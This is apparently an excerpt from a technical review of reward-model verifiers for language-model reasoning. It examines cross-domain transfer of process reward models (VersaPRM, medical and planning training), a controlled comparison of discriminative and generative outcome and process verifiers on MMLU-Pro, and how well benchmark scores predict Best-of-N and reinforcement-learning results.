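The paper also argues that VersaPRM's advantage grows with distance from mathematics. This holds against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which VersaPRM beats by 1.7 points in mathematics, 2.9 in neighbouring subjects and 2.9 in the rest. But the two verifiers have different base models, and Qwen's is specialised for mathematics. LlamaPRM800K is a better comparison because VersaPRM started from it. VersaPRM leads it by 3.5 points in mathematics, just under 3.0 in neighbouring subjects and about 2.5 in the rest. By this measure, multi-domain training helped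 slightly more in mathematics than elsewhere.

The test questions were new to VersaPRM, but all 14 subjects were in its training data, so none of these figures measures transfer to a new domain. They do support the claim that a verifier can learn to judge new questions in familiar subjects from a language model's step labels, even though the developers estimate that about a quarter of those labels are wrong.

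To test whether VersaPRM had only learned what MMLU-Pro questions and solutions look like, its developers trained two copies of LlamaPRM800K further, one on the mathematics part of their data and the other on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. Both copies were trained on the same number of examples in the same question format, so they should have done equally well if only format mattered. The copy trained on all subjects did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics.

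Judging from the published totals, mathematics contributed at most 500 of the 5,750 training questions, or about 7,300 solutions. A random sample of that size would contain roughly 500 solutions from each subject. So a small amount of data from each subject seems to have been more useful than 7,300 solutions in mathematics alone.

The paper attributes this result to the diversity of the training data. But the mixed version was trained on every test subject, so the result would look the same if the 500 law solutions had helped only in law and the 500 history solutions only in history. The only evidence of transfer is the slight improvement in mathematics, because the mixed version was trained on less than a tenth as much mathematics as the other version. This evidence is weak because both versions started from a verifier already trained on PRM800K, so further mathematics training may have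 added little, and because the test had only 150 mathematics questions.

### Three results that seem to show transfer

Other studies tested verifiers in fields that really were absent from their step labels, and found better results than VersaPRM's mathematics baselines would suggest.

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one process reward model (PRM) on mathematics and another on programming problems, both starting from Qwen2.5-72B. On four coding tests, each PRM chose the best of eight programs per problem from each of three generators. Across the 12 combinations of generator and test, the average score was 60.8% with majority voting, 62.6% with the code PRM and 63.6% with the mathematics PRM. The mathematics PRM beat the code PRM in eight combinations, lost in two and tied in two.

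The transfer gap is about −0.9 points, meaning that training on the target domain gave worse results than training on a different one. This is more likely to reflect better mathematics data than a benefit from training on another domain. Chen and colleagues kept only the mathematics steps on which several language models agreed about the location of the error, but they describe no such filter for the code data and don't give the size of the code training set. Some of the differences are also tiny, such as the mathematics PRM's 2.5-point lead on HumanEval+ with the 32B coding generator, which amounts to four problems out of 164.

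**Medicine to mathematics.** Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a process reward model (PRM) on 6,870 medical questions, each with one sound and one flawed solution. The training used no mathematical step labels, but the model's score on ProcessBench, a mathematics test, rose from 10.8 to 55.3. It outscored six of the nine mathematics PRMs in the comparison. Two of the other three led by margins small enough to be chance, and the best scored 73.1. On PRMBench, another mathematics test, where most of the errors were planted, the medical PRM's score rose from 29.6 to 64.3, just behind the leader's 65.5.

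**Planning to other reasoning**

Pisano and Navigli generated about a million labelled steps from 11 kinds of planning puzzle, such as stacking blocks and sliding tiles. A planning program works out the best next move from any position, so no human or language model has to label the steps. An optimal move gets a reward of 1, a valid but slower one gets 0.75, one that the plan must later undo gets 0.5, one that makes the goal unreachable gets 0.25, and an impossible one gets 0.

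They trained PRMs on a mathematics set, either PRM800K or Math-Shepherd's training data, with and without an equal number of planning examples. Math-Shepherd's step labels come from sampled continuations. They also gave planning examples to a finished mathematics PRM. Each cell shows the score without planning data, then the score with it.

| Starting point | ProcessBench | MR-Ben, five subjects outside mathematics | Rooms puzzle |
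|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 | 25.7 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 | 63.7 → 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 | 0.0 → 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (finished PRM) | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 | 17.3 → 90.3 |

The Rooms puzzle is a held-out test, since no verifier trained on it. An agent has to switch off the lights in a set of rooms whose doors break after one use. All four verifiers did well on it after training on the ten other puzzles. But the Rooms steps came from the same kind of text template as the training steps, so this shows transfer between closely related puzzles in a familiar format.

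The paper's average of 13.4% makes the improvements in mathematics look larger than they are, because it is a relative improvement and most of it comes from the weak Math-Shepherd verifier. For the first three rows, adding the planning data also doubled the size of the training set. A control with an equal amount of extra mathematics data would show how much of the improvement came from planning.

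### Shared calculation skills

Transfer may occur because fields share skills, most obviously calculation. This explanation fits the results for mathematics PRMs on MMLU-Pro fairly well. Outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gained most in physics and chemistry, followed by business (1.7 points) and engineering (1.5).

An explanation based on shared arithmetic doesn't fit the medical result. Only about 3% of the error labels in MedPRMBench's test set concern quantities, so a verifier could hardly have learned to check algebra from similar training data. The planning puzzles involve almost no arithmetic either.

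A more general skill, such as noticing that a step contradicts an earlier one, could still transfer. Pisano and Navigli read 100 cases and found that planning data made PRMs better at catching solutions that set the problem up wrongly, for example by assuming a constraint that wasn't in the question. They suggest that learning to check whether a move is allowed also teaches PRMs to check assumptions. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading examples.

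Chen and colleagues looked for shared reasoning patterns more directly. They measured how similarly solutions to mathematics problems and coding problems affect a language model's internal weights. Similarity was 26.75 for ordinary solutions and 30.95 when PRMs had picked the solutions in both fields. They took this increase as a sign that PRMs select similar patterns across domains. However, using PRM-picked solutions in only one field raised similarity by 2.3 points for mathematics and 2.7 for code. Those two increases add up to more than the 4.2-point rise from using picked solutions in both fields, so the picked solutions are no more alike than two separate preferences would make them.

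One of these preferences may be for solutions that stop to reconsider, which scored higher in an example from the paper. Such a preference could help in both mathematics and coding without the PRM checking the work in either.

### Knowledge in the base model

A verifier may already know the target field from pretraining, in which case training on another field only has to teach it how to use that knowledge. The best evidence comes from MedPRMBench, where Zheng and colleagues repeated the medical training with other base models:

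| Base model | Score on MedPRMBench | Score on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.2 | 25.2 |

All three verifiers learned the medical task equally well, but in mathematics the Llama verifier scored less than half as high as the Qwen3-8B one. Even the Qwen model with half as many parameters scored twice as high as Llama. Each model was trained only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but a gap of 25 to 30 points is unlikely to be. All three were trained on the same medical data, so the mathematical ability probably came from the base model.

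*VersaPRM* reports that a verifier based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse than the Llama version when trained on the same multi-domain data, and attributes this to the mathematics model's limited general knowledge. In the planning study, the Llama verifier trained with planning data scored 13.6 points below its Qwen counterpart on ProcessBench but 2.2 points above it on the other subjects in MR-Ben.

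This explanation could also account for the whole mathematics-to-code result. Qwen2.5-72B is a large general model that had probably seen a lot of code, and Chen and colleagues report no score for it as a verifier before PRM training. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the PRM's success in coding came from its mathematics training.

The source of a verifier's skill matters a lot for claims about training data, though it may not matter to a user who only wants a verifier that works. For example, medical step labels improve mathematical verification in Qwen3-8B, but they may not do so in a model that knows little mathematics.

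### The task format and a usable threshold

The rise from 10.8 to 55.3 on ProcessBench exaggerates what the medical PRM learned. Before training, Qwen3-8B had never needed to mark each step with a plus or a minus. Zheng and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.5 or above. The untrained model scored 10.8 on ProcessBench with one prompt and 2.0 with another. On PRMBench, where the acceptance rates are available, it accepted only 10% to 18% of the correct steps. A model that rejects nearly everything will score badly whatever it knows about mathematics, so learning where to put the threshold would be enough to improve its score substantially.

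They tested this by comparing the trained PRM with the untrained model on PRMBench at the same acceptance rate for correct steps. To match the rates, they divided the records into five parts and chose the untrained model's threshold for each part using the other four. Both then accepted about 98% of correct steps. The trained PRM found 24.7% of the errors, and the untrained model found 7.6% or 8.5%, depending on the prompt.

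The medical training did more than fix the threshold, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also rose from about 0.65 to 0.79. But the trained PRM still missed three-quarters of the errors in this test, a much less impressive result than the ProcessBench scores suggest.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of medical content from the effect of practice at the task. Any set of labelled steps might have taught Qwen3-8B to judge one step at a time. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this. The missing control is a verifier with the same base model, trained on as many step labels from a third field. PRMBench is also linked to the training data, because MedPRMBench adapted most of its error types from PRMBench's list. A verifier that has learned what planted errors look like in medicine may recognise them in mathematics. ProcessBench is better evidence on this point because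 its errors are mistakes language models actually made.

Two further experiments suggest that such surface cues are at least partly responsible. In the first, Zheng and colleagues replaced each medical question with an unrelated one and left the solution alone. The PRM's verdict stayed the same for 96.7% of steps, so its verdicts seem to depend mostly on the solution's text and very little on the question. In the second, they gave a simple word-counting classifier single steps without the question or the neighbouring steps. It separated correct from flawed steps with an AUROC of 0.75 on a sample matched for length and position. Such cues could transfer to another field without any understanding of it, but so could a real ability to spot contradictions within a solution.

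The planning results raise the same doubt about thresholds. This table splits the MR-Ben scores into their two parts, averaged over the five subjects outside mathematics:

| Starting point | First errors found, without → with planning data | Correct solutions accepted, without → with planning data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 18.9% → 26.4% | 54.3% → 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 15.8% → 25.8% | 75.9% → 59.9% |
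| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 2.4% → 10.6% | 98.4% → 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (finished PRM) | 17.9% → 21.4% | 75.9% → 66.2% |

In every row, the PRM with planning data found more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions. A stricter threshold on the original PRM could have had a similar effect, and this trade raises the harmonic mean when a verifier starts out too lenient. Comparing the PRMs at the same acceptance rate, as was done for the medical PRM, would show whether planning data did more than that. On the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, both PRMs trained on PRM800K found about ten points more of the first errors with planning data, and also accepted slightly more correct solutions. This is better evidence, because changing the threshold can't improve both rates at once.

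Learning the task format isn't enough for a PRM to transfer to a new domain. Pisano and Navigli trained one PRM only on planning data. It scored 84.0 on the Rooms puzzle but 18.4 on ProcessBench, far below the 55.3 of a PRM trained only on medicine. The two had different base models, so the comparison is loose. But the medical solutions are ordinary prose and the planning steps follow templates, which may be why training on medicine helped more on ProcessBench.

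The format also complicates the claim that transfer is asymmetric. Zheng and colleagues report that the medical PRM performs about as well as mathematics PRMs on mathematics tests, while the best mathematics PRM finds only 31.7% of the errors in MedPRMBench. They excluded three of the six mathematics PRMs they tried because those failed to reproduce their published ProcessBench scores, so a software problem might have explained any weakness in medicine. But the medical PRM was trained on MedPRMBench's own training set, whose errors were produced by the same process as those in the test. None of the mathematics PRMs had that advantage on ProcessBench or PRMBench. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from training and testing on the same benchmark.

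### Running the missing test

VersaPRM's data is public, so other researchers could run the left-out test that its developers didn't. For each of the 14 subjects, they would train one verifier on all the data except that subject's. They would train a second verifier on data that includes the subject but drops an equal number of solutions from the other 13, and test both on the left-out subject. This takes 28 training runs. Each can take fairly little compute, because the developers trained for a single pass over the data and updated only a small set of added weights.

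LlamaPRM800K is the baseline because it was trained on none of this data. In law, it gained 0.97 points and VersaPRM gained 7.93. If a verifier trained without law data gained five points in law, other fields would account for more than half of VersaPRM's improvement over the baseline, whereas a gain of one point would mean they account for almost none of it.

A single subject has too few questions to give a clear answer. VersaPRM's entire improvement over LlamaPRM800K in law is seven points, and a test with 150 questions could easily miss a gap of that size. The average over all 14 subjects is more useful, but VersaPRM's average improvement is 3.1 points, not far above the smallest gap the whole test can reliably detect. More questions per subject would help more than further training runs.

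The researchers should also leave related subjects out of training together. Training on chemistry and engineering helps prepare a verifier for physics, so a small gap in physics is weak evidence of transfer to a distant field. A harder test would leave out all the calculation-heavy subjects at once, or law, history and philosophy together. The researchers should test changes of format afterwards, one at a time, for example by testing the same law verifier on law questions without answer options.

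Finally, evaluators should repeat the comparison with at least one other base model. This doubles the work, but the MedPRMBench results suggest that a transfer gap measured with Qwen could be very different with Llama.

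## Comparing kinds of verifier: the fourteen-domain experiment

To choose which kind of verifier to train, an evaluator has to compare them under equal conditions. Most published comparisons use verifiers with different base models and training data, so a PRM may beat an ORM only because its base model was better. Lee and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training all four kinds (discriminative and generative ORMs and PRMs) on the same questions and testing them on the same candidate solutions.

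### The set-up

In the main experiment, every verifier started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The questions, solutions and step labels came from *VersaPRM*. The generative verifiers also learned from written checks. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, wrote four checks of every solution, and the team kept only the checks that agreed with the labels.

| Verifier | What it learned from | Score for a solution | Training examples | Seconds per solution |
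|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | Whether the final answer is right | One number | 84,098 solutions | 0.0005 |
| Discriminative PRM | Step labels, up to the first wrong step | Lowest step score | 84,098 solutions | 0.0005 |
| Generative ORM | Checks with the right final verdict | Probability of "Yes", averaged over ten checks | 171,780 checks | 0.0571 |
| Generative PRM | Checks with the right verdict on each step | Probability of "Yes", averaged over ten checks | 94,156 checks | 0.0306 |

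The generative PRM stops at the first step it judges wrong, then answers "No". The discriminative and generative verifiers also differed in a few training settings. When Lee and colleagues varied these settings for the two PRMs, accuracy with 16 candidates changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

### Mathematics favours step labels

The team first ran the comparison in mathematics, with smaller base models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and the human step labels in PRM800K. The results matched earlier work. When picking the best of 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM. With the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the discriminative ORM also did worse than majority voting. The generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

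But when training the mathematics ORMs, Lee and colleagues counted a solution as right only if every step was right, not just the final answer, because PRM800K has good step labels. Both the ORMs and the PRMs therefore learned to reject a solution that reaches the right answer despite a wrong step. On MMLU-Pro, only the PRMs learned this. The ORMs learned from the answer key, which also decides the test score, and that change alone could have helped them.

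### Results on MMLU-Pro

The table gives Best-of-16 accuracy, in percent, on 2,063 questions from the 14 subjects. The verifier results are averages over five training runs.

| Generator | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
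| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 |

The generative ORM came first with every generator, by 2.0 to 5.0 points. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with two other base models, so this result is fairly solid. The advantage of step labels also disappeared, since the two discriminative verifiers were only 0.2 points apart on average. The rule for combining step scores made a bigger difference, as the discriminative PRM scored 1.4 points lower with the mean than with the minimum.

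The claim that the generative PRM is "not competitive" is harder to support. With 16 candidates, its average was level with those of both discriminative verifiers. It ranked last with three generators but second with Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. It was weaker with fewer candidates, averaging 60.9% with four, compared with 62.5% for the discriminative ORM and 62.1% for the discriminative PRM.

The discriminative verifiers were least useful on solutions from the strongest generator, Llama-3.1-70B. The discriminative ORM scored only 0.1 points above majority voting on them, while the generative ORM scored 4.0 points above it. An evaluation that used only the three smallest generators would not have shown this.

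Lee and colleagues also describe the generative ORM's gains as consistent across every domain. The overall lead is well supported, but about 150 questions per subject are too few to establish a lead of four or five points in law or history separately.

### Science, medicine and law exams

The team then took the verifiers trained on MMLU-Pro and tested them on three other datasets: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exams) and LEXam (law exams). MMLU-Pro includes science, health and law, so this tests the verifiers on new datasets in familiar fields.

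On GPQA-Diamond, the generative ORM again did best. In medicine and law, the two fields where Lee and colleagues most want reliable verification, both generative verifiers clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative ORM was ahead of the generative PRM on solutions from SmolLM3-3B, and the two were about equal on solutions from Gemma-2-9B.

The medical and legal results cover only those two generators. Lee and colleagues left out the other three because their performance fell badly, even compared with random guessing. For Llama-3.1-70B, a problem with the prompt or answer extraction seems more likely than a lack of medical knowledge, since a single solution from it was right 66% of the time on MMLU-Pro. The exclusion wasn't based on how the verifiers did, so it probably doesn't favour one kind, but it removes the strong generator that revealed differences between the verifiers on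 MMLU-Pro.

### Training on one subject at a time

Lee and colleagues also trained a separate verifier of each kind on each subject and tested it on that subject. The discriminative verifiers were much less accurate than when trained on all 14 subjects, and the ORM's accuracy dropped slightly more than the PRM's. The generative verifiers lost little accuracy, and in some subjects they improved.

They conclude that generative verifiers need less data, and some of the training sets were indeed small, with 81 questions in history and 110 in computer science, compared with 500 in law. Generative verifiers probably need less because the base model could already write out a check in words before verifier training, while a discriminative verifier has to learn a new kind of output. The published tables don't include the untrained base model as a verifier, so they don't show how much of the generative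 verifiers' accuracy was there before training.

This experiment shows that adding data from other subjects helped a discriminative verifier. It doesn't measure transfer, because the test subject was always in the training data.

### The cost of writing out checks

The generative ORM took 0.0571 seconds per solution, about 114 times as long as the discriminative verifiers, which took 0.0005. At these speeds, scoring 16 candidates takes about 0.9 seconds instead of 0.008, a difference that a user asking one question would hardly notice. Scoring a million solutions would take about 16 hours instead of eight minutes. The generative PRM was 1.87 times faster than the generative ORM because it stops at the first error.

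Using the time to give a faster verifier more candidates would probably not work better. In the tables, the generative ORM averaged 67.3% with eight candidates, compared with 65.6% for the discriminative ORM with 16. Lee and colleagues didn't test another option, a much larger discriminative verifier that takes as much compute to run as ten written checks.

### Why errors might accumulate with length

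Lee and colleagues give two explanations for the PRMs' results. The first is that a PRM makes a small error at each step, and these errors add up in long solutions.

Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is right, given that all earlier steps are. The probability that a solution with $T$ steps is right is then the product $u_1 u_2 \cdots u_T$. Suppose a PRM estimates each $u_t$ and multiplies the estimates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the error in the log of the final score, $\Delta$, is the sum of the $T$ step errors. The theorem for discriminative PRMs makes these assumptions about the errors:

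- The random part of the step errors has a variance of at least $\sigma^2$, averaged over the steps.
- Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated.
- Errors closer together may partly cancel, but their covariance is never below $-\rho$.
- The noise outweighs the cancelling, so $\sigma^2 > 2k\rho$.

It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T.$$

The expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. A generative PRM also varies randomly because its checks are sampled, which adds a term $\tau^2$ inside the bracket. For ORMs, Lee and colleagues assume that the noise variance stays below a constant at any length, and get a bound that doesn't depend on $T$.

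If $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, $k = 1$ and $\rho = 0.002$, the bound is $0.006\,T$. With five steps the typical log error is at least 0.17, which means the score is off by a factor of about 1.19. With 20 steps it is at least 0.35, or a factor of 1.41. If an ORM has a typical log error of 0.3 at every length, its squared error is 0.09, and the PRM's bound exceeds that only beyond 15 steps. So the theorem doesn't imply that PRMs are worse at the lengths found in a particular test.

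Other gaps between the theorem and the experiment are bigger. The theorem's ORM half is close to an assumption, since an ORM may well make larger errors on a 60-step solution than on a five-step one. The theorem also multiplies step scores, while the experiments used the lowest step score for the discriminative PRM and the probability of a final "Yes" for the generative one.

A version of the argument does hold when a solution's score is its lowest step score. If a PRM wrongly gives a very low score to 2% of sound steps, a sound five-step solution has a 90% chance of containing no such errors, but a sound 20-step solution has only a 67% chance.

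The results for different ways of combining step scores don't fit the theory well, though. Averaging should make random errors cancel in long solutions, yet it did worst, perhaps because an average can hide a fatal error. Multiplying the scores came within 0.2 points of taking the minimum.

### The evidence on length

Lee and colleagues sorted solutions by length into eight groups, the shortest with one or two steps and the longest with 14 to 162. As length increased, the PRMs' F1 scores fell considerably relative to the ORMs'. These scores used a fixed threshold of 0.5, and a threshold that varied with length might recover some of the loss.

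They also compared the 14 subjects, correlating each verifier's gain over majority voting with the average number of steps:

| Verifier | Correlation with length | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 0.316 | −0.26 to 0.72 |
| Discriminative PRM | −0.058 | −0.57 to 0.49 |
| Generative ORM | 0.399 | −0.17 to 0.77 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 | −0.86 to −0.11 |

With 14 points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation does. The discriminative PRM's is almost exactly zero, although the theorem applies to it too. Lee and colleagues count all four correlations as support for the theory, but the data fit a narrower claim, that length hurts generative PRMs.

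Even that claim is uncertain. The correlation of −0.608 has a p-value of about 0.02, which wouldn't be significant after correcting for four tests. Subjects with long solutions also differ from the others in difficulty and headroom, both of which affect the gain over majority voting.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

A longer solution also gives the generator more chances to make a mistake and then correct it. Suppose a solution's second step says that 7 × 8 is 54, its fourth step corrects this to 56, and the final answer is right. A discriminative PRM might score the steps 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, and the lowest score, 0.10, would rank the solution below almost any other. The generative PRM stops at step two, so it never reaches the correction.

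To test this, Lee and colleagues looked at the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, 15.3% of the total. PRMs got particularly low F1 scores on them. Moving from the 1.5-billion to the 7-billion base model improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because the larger PRMs had learned more thoroughly to treat any solution with a wrong step as incorrect.

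Every solution in this test has a right final answer, so there is nothing the verifier should reject. Precision is 100% for any verifier that accepts at least one solution, and F1 depends only on the acceptance rate $r$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

A verifier that accepts everything scores 100%. The score is also the same whether an ORM accepts such a solution because it detected the correction or because it missed the mistake. Some of these solutions may reach the right answer by luck rather than by correcting the mistake, and a verifier meant to judge reasoning should reject those.

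The accumulation theorem can't explain these cases either. Its proof assumes that if the final step is right, all earlier steps were right too, which rules out recoveries.

### Replacing the intermediate steps

An ORM could also accept these solutions because it has memorised the answers. Lee and colleagues tested for this by keeping each solution's final step and replacing all the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores dropped sharply, and the drop was larger with the 7-billion-parameter base model.

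This is good evidence that the ORMs use the intermediate steps, but it doesn't show that they check whether the steps are correct. Steps from another solution may be about a different problem, and a verifier could detect that mismatch without checking the reasoning. Replacing a single step with a plausible but wrong one would be a harder test. The experiment used only mathematics, so it doesn't rule out memorised answers on MMLU-Pro.

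### How filtering removes long solutions

The second explanation is that the generative PRM's training data contained few of the long solutions it has to check at test time. A check entered the generative ORM's training set if its final verdict agreed with the label, but for the generative PRM, the verdict on every step up to the first wrong one had to agree. If QwQ-32B agrees with the step labels 95% of the time, independently at each step, 77% of checks on solutions with five sound steps survive, but only 36% of checks on solutions with 20. Filtering therefore removes mostly long solutions.

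In the experiment, filtering kept 51.1% of checks for the generative ORM and 28.0% for the generative PRM, with the PRM figure falling to 13.5% in engineering. Lee and colleagues measured the resulting shift in solution lengths with the Wasserstein distance, which here is roughly the average number of steps solutions would have to gain or lose for the training lengths to match the test lengths. The distance was 0.20 before filtering, and after filtering it was 0.53 for the generative ORM and 3.08 for the generative PRM. In mathematics, filtering had brought the training lengths closer to the test lengths.

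Across the 14 subjects, the distance correlated at −0.625 with the generative PRM's gain over majority voting. But engineering, with a distance of 12.7, accounts for almost 60% of the variation in distance, so the correlation depends heavily on one subject. The next largest distances are in chemistry, physics, mathematics and business, and the smallest is in history. If the explanation is right, the generative PRM loses most in subjects that rely on calculation. That fits poorly with the idea that PRMs work in mathematics and fail in subjects further from it.

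Two attempts to fix the filtering are more informative than the correlation. The first used Gemini 2.0 Flash to relabel the steps, which replaced about 60% of the labels. The second relaxed the rule so that a check no longer had to locate the first error exactly.

| Training data for the generative PRM | Checks that survive | Distance from test lengths | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0% | 3.08 | 64.3% |
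| New step labels | 44.0% | 3.27 | 64.8% |
| Relaxed rule | 45.5% | 2.00 | 64.8% |
| *Generative ORM, for comparison* | 51.1% | 0.53 | 70.0% |

The relaxed rule cut the distance by a third and gave the PRM nearly as many checks as the ORM, but it closed only about a tenth of the accuracy gap, so the number of training examples can't explain much of it. The length shift might still explain more, because the relaxed rule barely helped in engineering, where the problem was worst. The share of surviving checks there rose only from 13.5% to 14.1%.

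A direct test would be to train a generative ORM only on the solutions that passed the PRM's filter. If its accuracy fell to about 64%, filtering would be the main cause of the gap between the two verifiers. If it stayed near 70%, the cause would more likely be the step-by-step verdicts.

### Wrong labels in training

Lee and colleagues studied label noise by randomly flipping some human step labels in PRM800K, then testing the PRMs on GSM8K. They varied the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step's label. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the noise, and the generative PRM was much less sensitive.

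They suggest that random noise may make a language model less likely to memorise its training data. The filter could be another reason. If it ran after the labels were flipped, it would have removed many of the false ones, because a careful check is unlikely to confirm a false label.

Errors in automatic labels are more systematic than random flips, so the size of the effect may differ on MMLU-Pro. In a rough check there, new labels from Gemini raised the discriminative PRM's accuracy with 16 candidates from 65.6% to 66.6%, a gain small enough that a different training seed could explain it.

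Label quality still complicates the main comparison. The ORMs learned from an answer key, while the PRMs learned from step labels, about a quarter of which may be wrong. The experiment is therefore a fair guide for a developer who has only automatic step labels outside mathematics, but it can't show how a PRM would perform with step labels from lawyers or doctors.

### The larger model behind the generative verifiers

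Only the generative verifiers learned from text written by QwQ-32B, a model more than twice their size, so part of the generative ORM's lead may come from this teacher. The teacher can't explain the whole lead, because the generative PRM had the same teacher and did no better than the discriminative verifiers on MMLU-Pro. Training a generative ORM on checks written by its own 14-billion-parameter base model would separate the benefit of writing out a check from the benefit of a larger teacher.

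Lee and colleagues list three limits: they trained the verifiers only by imitation, not by reinforcement learning, they updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and they gave the verifiers no tools. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, they also warned that they had tested only tasks with checkable answers, and that the results might not hold for open-ended writing. The current list omits this limit, although the new medical and legal tests didn't remove it.

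They recommend a generative ORM for mixed domains and long solutions, a discriminative verifier when speed matters most, and a discriminative PRM when solutions are short and step labels are clean. The evidence for the first two recommendations is good, at least for exam questions, but the evidence for the third comes only from mathematics problems.

### Later results

The clearest challenge comes from *ContextPRM* (Zhang, 2026), which reports a PRM that gains 6.5% over majority voting in nine non-mathematical MMLU-Pro subjects, compared with 2.2% for VersaPRM. The paper attributes this to training the PRM on whether the steps form a coherent argument, instead of whether each one is correct in isolation. If that is right, PRMs are weak partly because of what their labels measure, and better labels could change the ranking. The result doesn't contradict the generative ORM's lead, because it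 comes from weighted voting and there was no generative ORM trained on the same data.

In *GPRM*, Zhang and colleagues also found that a small PRM can be competitive outside mathematics. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.67 on the MMLU-Pro part of PPE, compared with 0.64 for an 8-billion-parameter chat reward model and 0.77 for a 70-billion-parameter one. But these models differ in many ways besides whether they score steps.

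Several studies have used verifiers as rewards in training rather than to pick answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) compared three generative reward models in mathematics. Average accuracy after training was 33.5% when the reward model judged only the outcome, 34.0% when it judged each step without explanation, and 41.1% when it explained its step verdicts in writing. Judging steps made almost no difference without the explanations. These results agree with Lee and colleagues' finding that writing out a check helps, but conflict with their finding that a written check works best with a single final verdict.

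*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared five reward schemes for small models on GSM8K. Rewarding only the reasoning steps gave the highest accuracy, 63.7%, while a mix of one-tenth process reward and nine-tenths outcome reward did worse than outcome reward alone. Wang and colleagues, who built the PRIME benchmark, found that rewarding sound reasoning as well as a right answer raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%. These studies support giving some weight to the reasoning, but their evidence comes from mathematics and engineering, where Lee and colleagues also found that step labels can help.

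*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) uses "outcome-based" and "process-based" differently from Lee and colleagues. Its outcome-based verifier receives only the final answer, while its process-based verifier receives the full reasoning. All four of Lee and colleagues' verifiers receive the full reasoning, so a higher score for process-based verification in *To Mix or To Merge* is not evidence about whether PRMs are better than ORMs.

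## What a cross-domain score says about use

A good score in many domains doesn't show that a verifier is ready for use. The score must also predict how well the verifier does its job, which is usually picking answers or supplying rewards in training. The verifier must stay accurate on solutions that were selected for high scores or produced by a model trained to get them. It must also stay accurate on solutions from the user's own generator, which may be stronger than the generators used in the test. If the task has no reference answers, the verifier must also judge qualities that no answer key covers.

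### Predicting gains in picking answers

Best-of-N and most benchmarks both require the verifier to rank several answers to the same question. Benchmark scores should therefore predict Best-of-N results fairly well, and the evidence suggests that they do.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five domains, the reward model must score one good reply above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The paper reports a strong correlation between benchmark scores and Best-of-N results.

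About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real chat users, and Malik and colleagues checked for overlap with 20 common tests. This makes the correlation more meaningful. If a benchmark reuses questions from the test it is supposed to predict, the two scores will agree partly because the questions are the same. PPE, for example, takes its correctness prompts from MMLU-Pro, MATH and other public tests.

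*RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger Best-of-N gains in mathematics and coding. It used one generator and measured the gains against that generator's single most likely answer. A reward model can beat this baseline and still do worse than majority voting.

### Predicting results in reinforcement learning

The link between scores and training results is weaker. Frick and colleagues trained one base model with several reward models and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between replies from two anonymous models. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench produced worse chat models.

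A negative correlation among top models can arise even when a benchmark is useful overall. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 across all reward models, but the best models' scores vary only 30% as much. Among the best, the correlation falls to about 0.37, and in a sample of eight it would be negative about one time in five. A benchmark can therefore be good for rejecting poor reward models but nearly useless for choosing between good ones.

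Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 gave a helpful signal for training, but the best reward model depended on the setup. Results could get much worse when the reward model and the generator came from different model families.

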